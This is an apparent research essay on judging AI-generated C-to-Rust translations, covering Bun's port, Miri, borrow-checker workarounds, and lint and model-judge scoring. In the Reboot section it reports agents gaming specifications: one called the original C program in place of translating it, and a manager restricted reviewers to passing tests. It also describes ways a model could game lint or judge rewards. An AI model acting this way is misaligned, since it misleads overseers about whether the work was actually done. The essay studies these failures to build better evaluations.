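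In July the port contained about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords covering about 27,000 lines, or about 4% of the code by Sumner's figures. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% were a single line, typically handling a pointer from C++ or calling a C library. Some unsafe code will always remain, because Bun is built on a JavaScript engine written in C++. The port has a far smaller share of unsafe code than C2Rust's output, but Bun's agents gave many functions safe signatures that had to be correct, whereas C2Rust marks its translated functions `unsafe` and so gives callers few guarantees.

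### PathString

Within days of the merge, a GitHub issue reported that one of those signatures was wrong. Bun's `PathString` type stores the location and length of a file path that some other part of the program owns. Abhay's KB's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) explains that its `init` function erases the lifetime of the slice it receives. A second function, `slice`, later rebuilds a reference from the stored address. ndiddy, in *Rust codebase fails Miri checks with dangling reference UB*, quotes the line that does so:

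```rust
unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(ptr as *const u8, self.len()) }
```

The issue included a short program that triggers the fault. Following the steps given in Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, such a program looks roughly like this:

```rust
let bytes: Box<[u8]> = Box::from(&b"index.js"[..]);
let path = PathString::init(&bytes);
drop(bytes);
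let name = path.slice();
```

`drop` frees the bytes, but `path` still holds their old address, so `name` refers to freed memory. None of the four lines needs `unsafe`. Miri, Rust's detector for undefined behaviour, stopped the issue's program with the message "encountered a dangling reference".

The Zig code relied on callers to keep the path's memory alive. A line-by-line port still relies on them, but a safe Rust signature implies that callers don't have to do this. The issue proves that the function was unsound, but not that any code in Bun actually freed a path too early. The fault surfaced before any stable release contained the port.

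The proposed fix marked the function `unsafe`. Callers would then have to write an unsafe block and, as in Zig, take responsibility for the memory. The function's signature now shows the risk, but the fix adds unsafe blocks, so a reward that penalised their number would have scored the unsound version higher. A more thorough repair would give the type a lifetime, as in `PathString<'a>`. The compiler would then reject the `drop` above, but every structure that stores a path would need a lifetime as well.

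The developers also fixed undefined behaviour in a function that reads UTF-16 files. According to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), the function had treated a `Vec` of bytes as a `Vec` of 16-bit units. Rust requires a program to free memory with the same alignment it requested, and the two types have different alignments. Many allocators ignore the difference, so ordinary tests are unlikely to fail.

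Exclusive references caused a subtler group of errors. When a method takes `&mut self`, nothing else may access the object while the method uses that reference, and the compiler optimises on that assumption. In Bun, a method may call back into JavaScript, which can change or free the same object through another pointer. The optimised method then continues with an old value from a processor register. michaellady recounts that the project's agents examined 277 suspicious places during the port and confirmed in the compiled machine code that 23 were miscompiled. Another 46 broke Rust's rules but happened to compile correctly at the time. The team changed its code generator to use shared references by default and fixed individual methods, though one of the 23 was still not fixed two days after the merge.

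In a security review after the merge, the developers discarded three automatically applied fixes. One had introduced a use-after-free, and another had stored a temporary reference where the program required one that lasts forever, which is again an invented lifetime.

### The audit of 13,365 unsafe blocks

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the port. A text search found 13,365 unsafe blocks, which the audit sorts into 15 patterns. Two AI classifiers independently answered three questions that required reading the code, and a third settled disagreements. Performance, the port from Zig and the boundary with C and C++ account for about two-thirds of the blocks. The audit estimates that about 9,300 blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 would stay unsafe. It measured only the four largest patterns block by block, so these totals are partly extrapolated.

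The audit's rule for a fix is stricter than a count. A block counts as fixed only if safe code can't cause undefined behaviour in a release build, the optimised version that users run. Debug assertions don't qualify. Applied to the buffer, one would look like this:

```rust
pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> i32 {
    debug_assert!(i < self.len);
    unsafe { *self.data.add(i) }
}
```

In a debug build, index 4 causes a panic. Release builds leave out the assertion by default, so the function reads past the array again. An evaluator who tested only debug builds would conclude that the function checks its index. The same difference had already caused a bug in the port, when a function call placed inside a `debug_assert!` disappeared from release builds and broke part of the development server.

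The rule also excludes wrappers that merely hide the condition the caller must meet, such as the helper crate's `read_i32` in the previous section. Replacing unsafe blocks with calls to such a function would not count as fixing them.

The first of the plan's eight steps is to repair safe functions that are currently wrong. According to the audit, this leaves the count unchanged. A team trying to reduce the count would have had no reason to start there, and an automatic reward based on the count would give no credit for the step. Sumner's figure in July was still about 13,000, which is consistent with either a lot of repair work or very little.

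### How Miri finds undefined behaviour

Miri interprets a simplified form of the code that the Rust compiler produces during compilation, rather than running the compiled program, and it keeps records that a real processor doesn't. For each block of memory, it tracks the size, whether the program has freed it and which bytes hold a value. For each pointer, it tracks which block the pointer came from. It checks every read and write against these records and stops at the first violation.

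Miri reports an out-of-bounds access when the earlier `main` calls `b.get(4)`, because the pointer belongs to a 16-byte block and the read would start at byte 16. It would also stop at `b.get(3)`, because nothing has written to the fourth slot. AddressSanitizer misses that read. Miri can also report the use of a slice after the array has moved, and a data race between two threads in `next_id`.

However, Miri reports no error if `main` reads only indexes 0 and 2, even though `get` is just as unsound. Soundness depends on every program that could call a function, and Miri checks only one run of one program. Rust's documentation for the tool, *Miri*, says that it fundamentally cannot ensure soundness. A clean run may only mean that there were too few tests, though an error does prove that the code is unsound.

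*Yuga* (2023) tested Miri on 27 synthetic bugs caused by wrong lifetimes, each with a function written to exploit it. Miri detected all 27 when it ran the exploits and none without them. Equivalence tests are a poor substitute for exploits because they mostly call a library as its C users did, with valid indexes and memory that is still live. Running them under Miri would catch undefined behaviour that occurs in normal use, but would miss the unsound `get`.

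Results can also depend on chance, such as the order in which threads run. Miri has an option to repeat a program with different random seeds, 64 by default, but it can't cover every order. Miri also needs a definition of what Rust forbids, and the rules for overlapping references are still experimental. Bun's developers run Miri on selected crates under the Tree Borrows rules. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found these rules significantly more permissive than the older Stacked Borrows, so a clean result depends partly on which rules the developer chose.

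For translated code, Miri's most serious limitation is that it can't normally follow a call into C. The same study combined Miri with an interpreter for compiled C and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust libraries. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) used another system, Capslock, to run 10,478 test cases from published crates that Miri could not fully run, and found eight previously unknown violations of Rust's rules at the boundary with foreign code. Miri can't normally run a C test harness like TRACTOR's either, so an evaluator who wants to use Miri on a translated library has to write callers in Rust.

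Verification tools can cover all inputs within the limits of a proof, but they also have gaps. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) notes that one of them, Kani, doesn't detect data races or violations of the rules on overlapping references. So a Kani proof would not rule out the threading errors above or the kind of miscompilation that Bun's agents found.

### Evidence from C-to-Rust translators

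No published study appears to have measured what fraction of the safe functions in C-to-Rust output are unsound. One of the closest figures is the 77 new bugs that Chen and colleagues found, but that total includes faults in unsafe functions and panics crossing into C, so it can't be used to calculate the fraction.

There is evidence that translators lose `unsafe` markers. In *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026) compared three translators with human-written Rust on seven Unix utilities. Because of recurring pitfalls in the output, they advise tool builders to preserve unsafe boundaries. One way to lose such a boundary is to produce a function that dereferences a raw pointer from its caller but doesn't have `unsafe` in its signature. Newer translators reduced some unsafe patterns but often introduced thread-safety concerns. The researchers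 also found that Clippy, Rust's standard linter, can miss memory problems in C-style code because many of its rules look for standard types such as `Vec`.

Repairing compiler errors can also produce unsound functions. All 116 programs that Chen and colleagues produced with C2SaferRust failed to compile at first, and the error they list for that tool is E0133, which the compiler gives when code performs an unsafe operation outside an unsafe block or function. Their repair agent, which worked from the compiler's messages, got all but 11 of the programs to compile. One quick repair for this error is to mark the enclosing function `unsafe`, which makes its callers responsible for safety and means they must be changed too. Another is to put an unsafe block around the operation, which changes only one place but leaves the function looking safe. Either repair is enough for a loop that stops when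 the program compiles, and the second usually takes fewer edits.

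## Satisfying the borrow checker with copies, reference counting and array indexes

A translator can also reach an unsafe count of zero with code that is entirely sound. The main obstacle is shared data, because C programs often keep several pointers to one object and change it through any of them, and the borrow checker rejects Rust references used this way. Translators can work around this without `unsafe` by copying the object, counting its owners at run time, or replacing pointers with array indexes. Experienced Rust programmers use all three methods, but each can also carry a C bug into Rust in a form that can't be detected by counting unsafe code.

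### Why a linked list does not translate into references

A doubly linked list shows the problem:

```c
struct Node { int value; struct Node *prev, *next; };
```

Suppose the list holds nodes A, B and C. Two pointers lead to B, one from A's `next` and one from C's `prev`, but Rust allows B only one owner. A can own B in a `Box`, and B can own C the same way, so a list with only `next` pointers translates easily. The `prev` pointers would have to be references, and no code may change A while B holds a reference to it. B lives as long as A does because A owns it, so no code could change the list once it was linked. If B held a mutable reference instead, nothing else could use A at all.

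Emre, Boyland and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*, measured how far the borrow checker's rules limit automatic conversion. They started from C2Rust's output, where a pointer may have to stay raw for other reasons, such as arithmetic or casts. They replaced those operations with stand-ins that don't require raw pointers, which changed what the programs did but preserved which pointers shared data and for how long. Even then, Laertes's method could convert only 12% of the pointers to safe references, and an improved version converted 21%.

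Many of the remaining pointers may be harmless. The method groups pointers that the program assigns to one another, and if one pointer in a group has to stay raw, they all do. In the terminal program tmux, four such pointers kept 85% of the 4,635 pointers raw. The low percentages are therefore partly due to a crude analysis that converts pointers without redesigning the program around them.

### What human translators did

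People do redesign the program. In *Translating C To Rust: Lessons from a User Study*, Ruishi Li and colleagues (2024) asked students on a computer security course to translate C programs of 322 to 536 lines without using `unsafe`. The students had little experience of Rust and were given 20 days. The study analyses 31 translations of eight programs.

One of these programs, the text formatter `fmt`, has a loop with two pointers into the same line of text. One moves along the line and replaces tabs with spaces. The other skips the leading blanks and later marks where printing should start. In Rust, the first would have to be a mutable reference for the whole loop, which rules out using the second. Li and colleagues conclude that no safe translation can both keep the loop's structure and turn the two pointers into references.

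In 25 of the 31 translations, the students removed pointers altogether, for example by storing the line as a Rust `String` and calling its methods. In 13, they cloned data so that reads and writes went to different objects. None used reference counting for data on the heap or stack. The automatic tools in the study mostly kept C2Rust's line-by-line structure and tried to convert its pointers instead.

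For each program, Li and colleagues timed the redesigned translation that behaved most like the C. Five of the eight ran faster than the C, one was slightly slower, and two were about 10% and 40% slower. But nearly all the translations differed from the C on some inputs, for instance because a `String` can't hold text that is not valid UTF-8. The programs are mostly text utilities, so the study provides little evidence about software built around linked structures.

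### Copying the data

Cloning is the simplest workaround. Suppose a C program changes the buffer's first element through a second pointer:

```c
int *first = b->data;
*first = 99;
```

`buf_get(b, 0)` now returns 99. A translator that wants to avoid two overlapping borrows might write this for the `Vec` version:

```rust
let mut first = b.data.clone();
first[0] = 99;
```

The buffer still holds 10, because `first` is now a separate array. Rust's compile-time guarantees all remain, and the program needs no extra run-time checks. Copying takes time and memory in proportion to the size of the data. The greater risk is a wrong result, since neither the compiler nor the running program reports that the two arrays no longer match. An equivalence test finds the error only if it writes through one name and then reads through the other.

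Rust sometimes makes such copies without an explicit `clone`. *Scylla* (Fromherz and Protzenko, 2024) gives the example of putting an array of integers into a `Box`, which copies the array and leaves the original usable. The paper's translator, also called Scylla, converts a subset of C into safe Rust by fixed rules and forbids any use of the original name after such a copy. If the C code does use that name later, Scylla stops with an error and the programmer has to change the C.

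Copying can also be the right fix. One program in the user study, a URL parser, kept using its input string after the caller might have freed it. Every student who translated the parser copied the string, which removed the use-after-free. Copying is harmless here because the parser doesn't need to see later changes to the caller's string.

Copying small arrays can also have little effect on speed. When Fromherz and Protzenko prepared Microsoft's encryption code FrodoKEM for translation, such copies made up about 17% of their changes, and the Rust ran no slower than the C. Sometimes the borrow rules require the caller to make the copy. In C, a program could give the ChaCha20 encryption function the same array for input and output. The signature of Scylla's Rust version forbids this, so a caller who wants to overwrite the message with its encrypted form has to copy it first.

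### Counting owners and checking borrows at run time

Rust's standard library has two types that together allow shared, changeable data. `Rc` lets an object have several owners, counts them, and frees the object when the count reaches zero. `RefCell` checks the borrow rules while the program runs. A doubly linked list can use both:

```rust
type Link = Option<Rc<RefCell<Node>>>;
struct Node { value: i32, prev: Link, next: Link }

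fn add(to: &RefCell<Node>, from: &RefCell<Node>) {
    let mut t = to.borrow_mut();
    t.value += from.borrow().value;
}
```

The program still can't use freed memory or hold two conflicting borrows, but a conflict that would have been a compiler error now causes a panic at run time. `add` works when its arguments are different nodes. If a caller passes the same node twice, the first line borrows it for writing, the second tries to borrow it again, and the program panics. The C equivalent, `to->value += from->value`, would double the value. Tests that always use two different nodes wouldn't reveal the difference.

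A similar mistake has occurred in translated code with a lock, which does a comparable job when several threads share data. Dehghan and colleagues describe a game that their translator, Rustine, turned into code that locked a global variable and then called functions that needed the same lock. The game froze until a developer changed the code to release the lock before those calls.

Reference counting can also leak memory. Suppose a function creates nodes A and B and links them in both directions. Each node has two owners, a local variable and the other node. When the function returns, the local variables disappear and both counts fall from two to one. Because the counts never reach zero, the memory is never freed, even though the program can no longer reach it. The usual remedy is to make the backward link, `prev`, a `Weak` reference, which doesn't count as an owner. Code that follows a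 `Weak` reference must first check whether the object still exists, and the check gives `None` if it doesn't.

*Cpp2Rust* (Popescu, Gouveia and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern mechanically to whole programs written in a subset of C++. It first wraps every variable in `Rc<RefCell<...>>` and represents each pointer as a weak reference plus an offset. A separate optimiser then removes wrappers that the program doesn't need. The translated font library WOFF2 was 2% slower at compression, but the image library Brunsli, which uses a lot of pointer arithmetic, was six times slower.

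Popescu and colleagues' support library calls `Rc::from_raw`, an unsafe function, to free memory, so an evaluator has to check dependencies here too.

### Reboot's interpreters

Some programs need shared, mutable objects. In JavaScript, several variables can refer to one object, and a change made through one is visible through the others. mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, manages these objects with a garbage collector, which periodically finds the objects a script can still reach and frees the others. When Wang and colleagues translated mujs with Reboot, the Rust version used `Rc<RefCell<...>>` instead.

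This accounts for one of the use-after-free bugs that Reboot removed, which came from an error in the collector. But the Rust version never frees reference cycles. Wang and colleagues call this a standard trade-off when leaks are acceptable. Leaks may not be acceptable in a long-running server. A JavaScript function and its prototype object normally refer to each other, so a script that keeps creating functions would probably use more and more memory. Tests that only compare the output of short scripts would not detect this.

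Across six interpreters, Reboot's translations took between 1.16 and 2.62 times as long as the C versions to run their test suites. These figures include the effect of every change to the programs, so they don't isolate the slowdown from reference counting. The translations contain no unsafe blocks and pass all the tests that were available to Reboot, but only 62% to 92% of separate hidden tests.

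The experiments also produced a clear case of specification gaming. Reboot normally removes features from the C program, translates the simplest version, and then restores the features one at a time. For comparison, Wang and colleagues asked the same agents to translate pocketpy, an interpreter for a subset of Python, in one step. In the first attempt, the translating agent called the original C program instead of translating it. In the second, the managing agent told the reviewing agents to check only tests that already passed. C-to-Rust agents have therefore been observed substituting the original program, so this risk is no longer only inferred from similar tasks.

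### Replacing pointers with indexes

The third workaround stores all the objects in one array, often called an arena, and refers to each by its position. A list node then contains integers in place of pointers:

```rust
struct Node { value: i32, prev: Option<usize>, next: Option<usize> }
struct List { slots: Vec<Option<Node>>, free: Vec<usize> }
```

The `Vec` owns every node, and the borrow checker places no restrictions on integers, so any number of nodes can store the same index. `free` lists the empty slots so the program can reuse them. Rust still checks that each index is within the array, but no longer checks that it refers to the intended object.

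Suppose the list holds 10, 20 and 30 in slots 0, 1 and 2, and another part of the program saves index 1 to find the 20 later. The program then deletes 20 and stores 40 in the emptied slot. The saved index now leads to 40, but the program doesn't panic and no undefined behaviour occurs. If the slots held login sessions, one user could receive another's session.

C can fail the same way when `malloc` reuses the memory of a freed object. The arena limits the damage because a stale index can reach only another node, not unrelated memory. But the program still follows an index to a deleted node and gets the node that replaced it.

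A generation counter detects this. Each slot stores a number that goes up by one whenever the program deletes the slot's object. A saved handle contains both the index and the generation at the time of saving, and a lookup compares the generations:

```rust
fn get(&self, h: Handle) -> Option<&Node> {
    let slot = self.slots.get(h.index)?;
    if slot.generation == h.generation { slot.node.as_ref() } else { None }
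}
```

| Step | Slot 1 holds | Slot 1's generation | Plain index 1 finds | Handle (index 1, generation 0) finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10, 20 and 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Delete 20 | nothing | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Add 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 | nothing |

Every slot and handle must store an extra number, and each lookup needs one more comparison. A 32-bit counter returns to its starting value after about 4.3 billion deletions from the same slot, and a very old handle could then match again. A handle from a different arena can also go undetected unless it records which arena it came from.

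No published study appears to report how often translators write arenas, or how much arenas slow translated C. Dehghan and colleagues did measure a related change in Rustine, which edits the C before translation to replace a pointer that moves through an array with the array and an index. When they switched this step off and retranslated the affected code, pointer arithmetic in the Rust rose by 83% on average, and unsafe lines by 64%.

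Fromherz and Protzenko did something similar by hand for the compression half of bzip2, which kept several pointers to the same data. They replaced the extra pointers with calculated offsets and ran bzip2's own tests on the modified C before translating it. The Rust version was 8% slower, but that includes the time to convert a 36-field structure between C and Rust.

### Telling design from evasion

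All three workarounds are accepted Rust practice. petgraph, a widely used graph library, identifies nodes by index, and `Rc` and `RefCell` are in the standard library because the borrow checker rejects some correct programs. The case against them is that a translator can use them to reproduce C's pointers without making any design decisions. Taken to the extreme, it could put the whole program's data in one array:

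```rust
pub fn buf_get(mem: &[i32], data: usize, i: usize) -> i32 { mem[data + i] }
```

If the buffer's numbers occupy positions 0 to 3 of the array `mem` and a secret PIN is at position 4, reading index 4 of the buffer returns the PIN. Rust's bounds check passes because position 4 is inside `mem`. The function is sound, Miri reports no errors, and every count of unsafe code is zero. An attacker could no longer use such a bug to corrupt memory outside the array, but could still read or overwrite the program's other data inside it. No C-to-Rust study appears to report a translator producing code like this. A penalty on unsafe code would not discourage it, and style scores might not either.

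An evaluator can distinguish design from evasion by checking whether the program needs the sharing and what happens when it makes the old C mistake. For the first check, the evaluator replaces a shared object with an ordinary owned value. If the program still compiles and passes its tests, the workaround was probably unnecessary. Popescu and colleagues' optimiser automates part of this by removing a reference counter when it finds only one owner. For the second, a few short tests are enough:

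| Workaround | Test | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Change an object through one name and read it through the other | The new value | The old value |
| `Rc<RefCell<...>>` | Pass the same object as both arguments | The same result as the C | A panic |
| `Rc<RefCell<...>>` | Link objects in a ring, drop them and count those still in memory | None | All of them |
| Arena index | Save a handle, delete its object, add another and use the handle | `None` or a panic | The new object |
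| Index into shared memory | Read one position past the end of an array | `None` or a panic | A neighbouring object's data |

The C program can supply the expected results for the first two tests if it allows such calls. Its behaviour is undefined for the last two, so the evaluator has to specify those results. By these criteria, mujs has a good reason to share objects but fails the ring test, so its reference counting is a reasonable design with a known defect. The single-array buffer fails both checks, because the `Vec` version works without shared memory and returns `None` for index 4.

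## Rewarding idiomatic code with lint counts and model judges

The buffer that keeps a whole program's data in one array is sound and has no unsafe code, and the default rules of Clippy, Rust's standard linter, would not flag its lookup. But a programmer fixing a bug in it would still be working with C's memory layout, with numbers in place of pointers, and few people would want to maintain such code. Wallach (2026) points out in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that TRACTOR, the DARPA program he manages, ultimately has to convince a team to abandon its C code for the new Rust version.

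Literal translations can also be very long. For `pwd`, the Unix utility that prints the current directory, Tadesse and colleagues counted 5,859 lines in C2Rust's version and 163 in a human-written one. Part of the difference is probably library code that the human-written version imports, but anyone maintaining C2Rust's version is responsible for all 5,859 lines.

Researchers usually measure how idiomatic code is by counting a linter's warnings or by asking a person or language model to score it against written criteria. No published C-to-Rust training run appears to have used either measure as a reward. (TRAVEL's learned reward predicts test results, not style.) Researchers already use both measures to compare translators, so turning them into rewards would be easy.

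### What a lint count measures

Each of Clippy's roughly 800 rules, called lints, matches a fixed pattern. For example, `needless_return` matches a `return` at the end of a function, where a Rust programmer would write just the value. For TRACTOR, Okhravi and colleagues run five groups of lints: correctness, suspicious code, complexity, performance and style. They also count the compiler's warnings.

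Several studies measure how idiomatic code is by counting warnings. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025) treats code with fewer alerts as more idiomatic. *C2RustXW* (2026) counts warnings and errors only in programs that compile, which could make a translator look better than it is if its output compiles only for easy programs. Dehghan and colleagues add readability measures to the warning count.

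The choice of denominator matters as much for lint warnings as it does for unsafe code. Suppose C2Rust's version of `cat`, with 7,460 lines, and the human version, with 890, each had 100 warnings. The rates would be 13 and 112 per thousand lines, so the longer program would look far better.

Averages per function have a similar weakness. TRACTOR reports average cyclomatic complexity, where a function's complexity is 1 plus its number of branches and loops. If a program has one function of complexity 9, adding four functions that each return a constant lowers the average from 9 to 2.6 without simplifying the original function.

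### SACTOR's two translations

Zhou and colleagues built SACTOR to get the behaviour right before improving the style. It splits a C program into types, global variables and functions, and translates each piece after the pieces it depends on. The first translation keeps the C interface and may use `unsafe`. C2Rust converts the types, and a language model translates everything else. SACTOR links each new piece into the original C program and runs the program's end-to-end tests. If they fail, the model gets the errors or a log of inputs and outputs, and has up to six attempts.

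In the second translation, the model removes the unsafe code and replaces C patterns with Rust ones. The analysis tool Crown supplies hints about which pointers own memory and which refer to arrays. The new functions' interfaces no longer match the C program, so the model also writes a short specification of how the C and Rust values correspond, such as which C field holds the length of a slice. A rule-based generator turns the specification into adapter code, and a language model fills in patterns the generator doesn't support. SACTOR then reruns the same tests.

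Zhou and colleagues measure idiom by the number of Clippy alerts, the fraction of code tokens in unsafe code, and the fraction of programs with no unsafe code at all. The success rates were:

| Source | Model | First translation | Idiomatic translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder-IR, 100 programs | DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 93% |
| CodeNet, 100 programs | DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 84% |
| CRUST-Bench, 50 programs | GPT-4o | 32 of 50 complete | 8 of those 32 complete |
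| libogg, 77 functions | GPT-4o | 100% | 53% |
| libogg, 77 functions | GPT-5 | 100% | 78% |

On small exercises, making the translation idiomatic barely reduces correctness. On CRUST-Bench, only 8 of the original 50 programs (16%) ended up fully idiomatic. The 85% and 52% success rates mentioned earlier are higher because they average the fraction of functions translated in each program.

Clippy alerts on CRUST-Bench fell from 2.96 to 0.28 per function, and the idiomatic translations contained no unsafe code. The second figure appears to cover only functions that passed their tests, which were probably the easier ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the alerts in the first translation of the audio library libogg largely to unsafe code. A reward that subtracted points for both alerts and unsafe code would therefore penalise some unsafe code twice.

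SACTOR's repair loop uses compiler errors and test results, but not Clippy's warnings, so the model had no direct incentive to avoid the patterns Clippy flags. The fall in warnings is therefore better evidence of improved style than it would be if the model had been trained to reduce them.

The tests can also prevent idiomatic code. *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of SACTOR that translated a library for balanced search trees. The C code stores a comparison function that takes two untyped pointers. Idiomatic Rust would make the tree generic so that the compiler could check the type of its elements. But SACTOR's test harness needed the raw pointers and could not convert between the two forms, so the main part of the tree stayed in C-like Rust. A style penalty would have penalized the translator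 for a limitation of the harness.

### Clippy and GPT-4o on the same programs

In *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, Tadesse and colleagues used the linter Clippy and the language model GPT-4o to evaluate four versions of each of seven Unix utilities. Human programmers wrote one version, and C2Rust, C2SaferRust and TranslationGym each produced one of the others. TranslationGym has a language model translate each function directly from C. The researchers sorted Clippy's lints into 18 categories, then asked GPT-4o to find problems in the code and assign them to the same categories.

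GPT-4o reported many problems in each of these categories: thread safety, error handling, panics and compatibility. Clippy produced no warnings about any of them in any version. For example, the C2Rust function `quote_n_mem` passes along a reference to a global variable that several threads could change at once. GPT-4o identified this danger, while Clippy warned that the function's documentation lacked a safety section. A translator could clear Clippy's warning by adding a paragraph to the documentation without making the function safer.

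Clippy also warned about some of the better code. TranslationGym replaced a global pointer with a wrapper type that controls access to it, and Clippy flagged the new type for lacking a standard way to create a default value. Clippy also flagged a human-written function because the first paragraph of the detailed explanation above it was too long, while TranslationGym's minimal comments passed.

By both measures, the human-written code was significantly better than C2Rust's, and C2SaferRust's was not significantly different from C2Rust's. TranslationGym's code was significantly better than C2Rust's by GPT-4o's warnings (p = 0.036) but not by Clippy's (p = 0.10). TranslationGym removed most of the misleading or hard-to-read patterns that Clippy flags in C2Rust's output, but its code had about ten times as many warnings for redundant code as any other version.

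GPT-4o was an inconsistent judge. Despite its instructions, it sometimes invented categories, such as "magic_numbers" and "inconsistency". Tadesse and colleagues also caution that a warning is not necessarily a defect.

These 2026 studies are the closest measurements of model judges on translated Rust, and both concern reliability. Neither tested whether adding misleading comments or names would change a model's verdict, and no C-to-Rust study appears to have done so. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer judges may be more consistent.

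### How TRACTOR scores idiom

In the TRACTOR team's trial on libgit2, ACTOR scored 4.2 out of 5 for idiom, and the next best system scored 3.6. Schesch and Ernst report these scores but don't explain how the team assigned them. Okhravi and colleagues describe a five-level rubric for human reviewers and include libgit2 among the benchmark's projects, so the scores probably came from this rubric or an earlier version of it.

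The reviewers first study the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. Each then scores the translation independently, records the reasons, and discusses any large disagreement with the others. They score six aspects of the code:

| Aspect | Signs of a low score | Signs of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Project structure | One large file, with every item public | Modules that follow the subject of the program |
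| Ownership | Clones everywhere to satisfy the borrow checker | A design that needs little shared data |
| Errors and unsafe code | Special values such as −1 for errors; unexplained `unsafe` | Clear error types; `unsafe` absent or fully documented |
| Types | Bare numbers and flags | Types that make misuse a compiler error |
| Control flow | Loops over index numbers | Iterators where they make the code clearer |
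| Naming and documentation | Public functions without documentation | Examples that compile and run |

Level 1 means a code reviewer would reject the code outright, and level 5 means it could serve as a teaching example. The rubric covers some workarounds that a count of `unsafe` uses misses, including unnecessary clones and overuse of `RefCell`. A reviewer would probably also give the single-array buffer a low score for types.

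A program can get a high idiom score without working. Only ACTOR came close to a correct translation of libgit2, so the program that scored 3.6 for idiom did not. A reward that added the idiom score to the test results would give such a program substantial credit.

The rubric caps the score for errors and unsafe code at 2 if Clippy reports a problem from its correctness or suspicious groups, and at 1 if the analysis tool rapx finds signs of undefined behaviour. The caps don't affect the other five scores, so if the overall score is a plain average, a program with undefined behaviour could still get (5 × 5 + 1)/6, or about 4.3, which is more than ACTOR's 4.2. TRACTOR assesses safety separately, so this is a problem only for someone who uses the idiom score alone.

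### Raising the score without improving the code

A translator can turn off a lint for one item with `#[allow(...)]`, or for a whole file or crate with `#![allow(...)]`. This is sometimes legitimate. In an example from Okhravi and colleagues, Clippy recommends replacing a literal value of pi with the standard library's constant, but the developer keeps the literal to reproduce the C program's output exactly and explains this in a comment. TRACTOR's automatic count can't distinguish such an exception from the project-wide suppression mentioned earlier.

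C2Rust's output begins with an attribute that turns off seven compiler warnings, including those for unused code and unconventional names. This lowers the warning count, although nobody trained C2Rust to do so. An evaluator can override such attributes with the compiler's `--force-warn` option and restore Clippy's configuration file before running Clippy. Legitimate exceptions then also appear as warnings, so someone has to review them.

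A translator can also change the code just enough to avoid the pattern:

```rust
for i in 0..v.len() { total += v[i]; }

let mut i = 0;
while i < v.len() { total += v[i]; i += 1; }
```

Clippy's `needless_range_loop` lint flags the first loop and suggests iterating over the elements directly. It doesn't flag the second, which is closer to C. A model rewarded for fewer warnings could learn to write the second kind of loop, though no study appears to report a translator doing this to lower its warning count.

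Code that looks cleaner can be less safe. Tadesse and colleagues examined `dot_or_dotdot`, a function that checks whether a file name refers to the current or parent directory. C2SaferRust replaced its pointer arithmetic with standard string functions and removed `unsafe` from the signature. The function still dereferences a raw pointer supplied by its caller, so the result is an unsound wrapper.

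Okhravi and colleagues found at least one translation with a safe internal function that never ran, because the unsafe wrapper that should have called it contained its own complete implementation. They don't say why the translator wrote it this way. A judge that read only the safe function might give it full marks, even though every call from C ran the unsafe code. Measuring which functions run during the tests would expose the problem.

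Comments and names could mislead a judge in a similar way. TRACTOR's rubric rewards `SAFETY` comments, which explain why an unsafe block is correct. These comments help reviewers when they are true, but a model trained on a judge's score might learn to write convincing explanations for incorrect code. This is an inference from the incentive, and nobody appears to have observed it in C-to-Rust training.

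### Testing the measures on two buffers

Here are two versions of the buffer, with `push` left out:

```rust
// Version 1
/// A growable list of integers.
#[derive(Debug, Default)]
pub struct Buf { data: Vec<i32> }

impl Buf {
    /// Creates an empty list.
    pub fn new() -> Self { Self::default() }

    /// Returns the element at `index`.
    pub fn get(&self, index: usize) -> i32 {
        // SAFETY: callers only use indexes below the length.
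        unsafe { *self.data.get_unchecked(index) }
    }
}

// Version 2
pub struct Buf { data: Vec<i32> }

impl Buf {
    pub fn new() -> Buf {
        return Buf { data: Vec::new() };
    }
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<i32> {
        if i >= self.data.len() {
            return None;
        }
        return Some(self.data[i]);
    }
}
```

Version 1 looks more polished, but `get_unchecked` skips the bounds check. The `SAFETY` comment is wrong because a safe function can't rely on its callers to pass valid indexes. Version 2 has no documentation and a clumsy style, but it handles every index correctly. The measures compare as follows:

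| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence tests at indexes 0 and 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Clippy warnings under the default rules | 0 | 3 |
| Unsafe blocks | 1 | 0 |
| Miri, running a program that calls `get(4)` | Undefined behaviour | No error |

Each tool's rules explain these results. Clippy gives version 2 three warnings, two for unnecessary `return` keywords and one for the missing default value. A reward based on tests and lints would therefore be higher for the version that can read past its array.

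A model judge might score either version higher. Version 1 has the documentation, standard traits and narrow, commented unsafe block specified in TRACTOR's rubric, while version 2 lacks most of these. The judge would therefore give version 1 the higher score unless it detected that the `SAFETY` comment is false, in which case it would mark version 1 down heavily.

### Making style scores harder to game

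A rubric can ask about specific design decisions instead of general quality. Before seeing any translation, a reviewer could write these questions for the buffer:

- Which value owns the array, and what frees it?
- What does `get` do when the index is too large, and which line ensures this?
- Can code outside the module change the length?

Version 1 fails the second question because no line checks the index. Adding a comment wouldn't change that, and the evaluator can often confirm an answer with a short test. However, writing the questions takes work for each program, and a reviewer can miss an important decision.

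In pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two translations, so it doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Repeating the comparison with the order reversed can reveal a preference for whichever translation comes first. A group of eight translations has 28 pairs, so checking both orders takes 56 judgments. But a judge misled by version 1's comment could still prefer that version in both orders. The method also produces a winner when every candidate is bad, so it needs a minimum standard.

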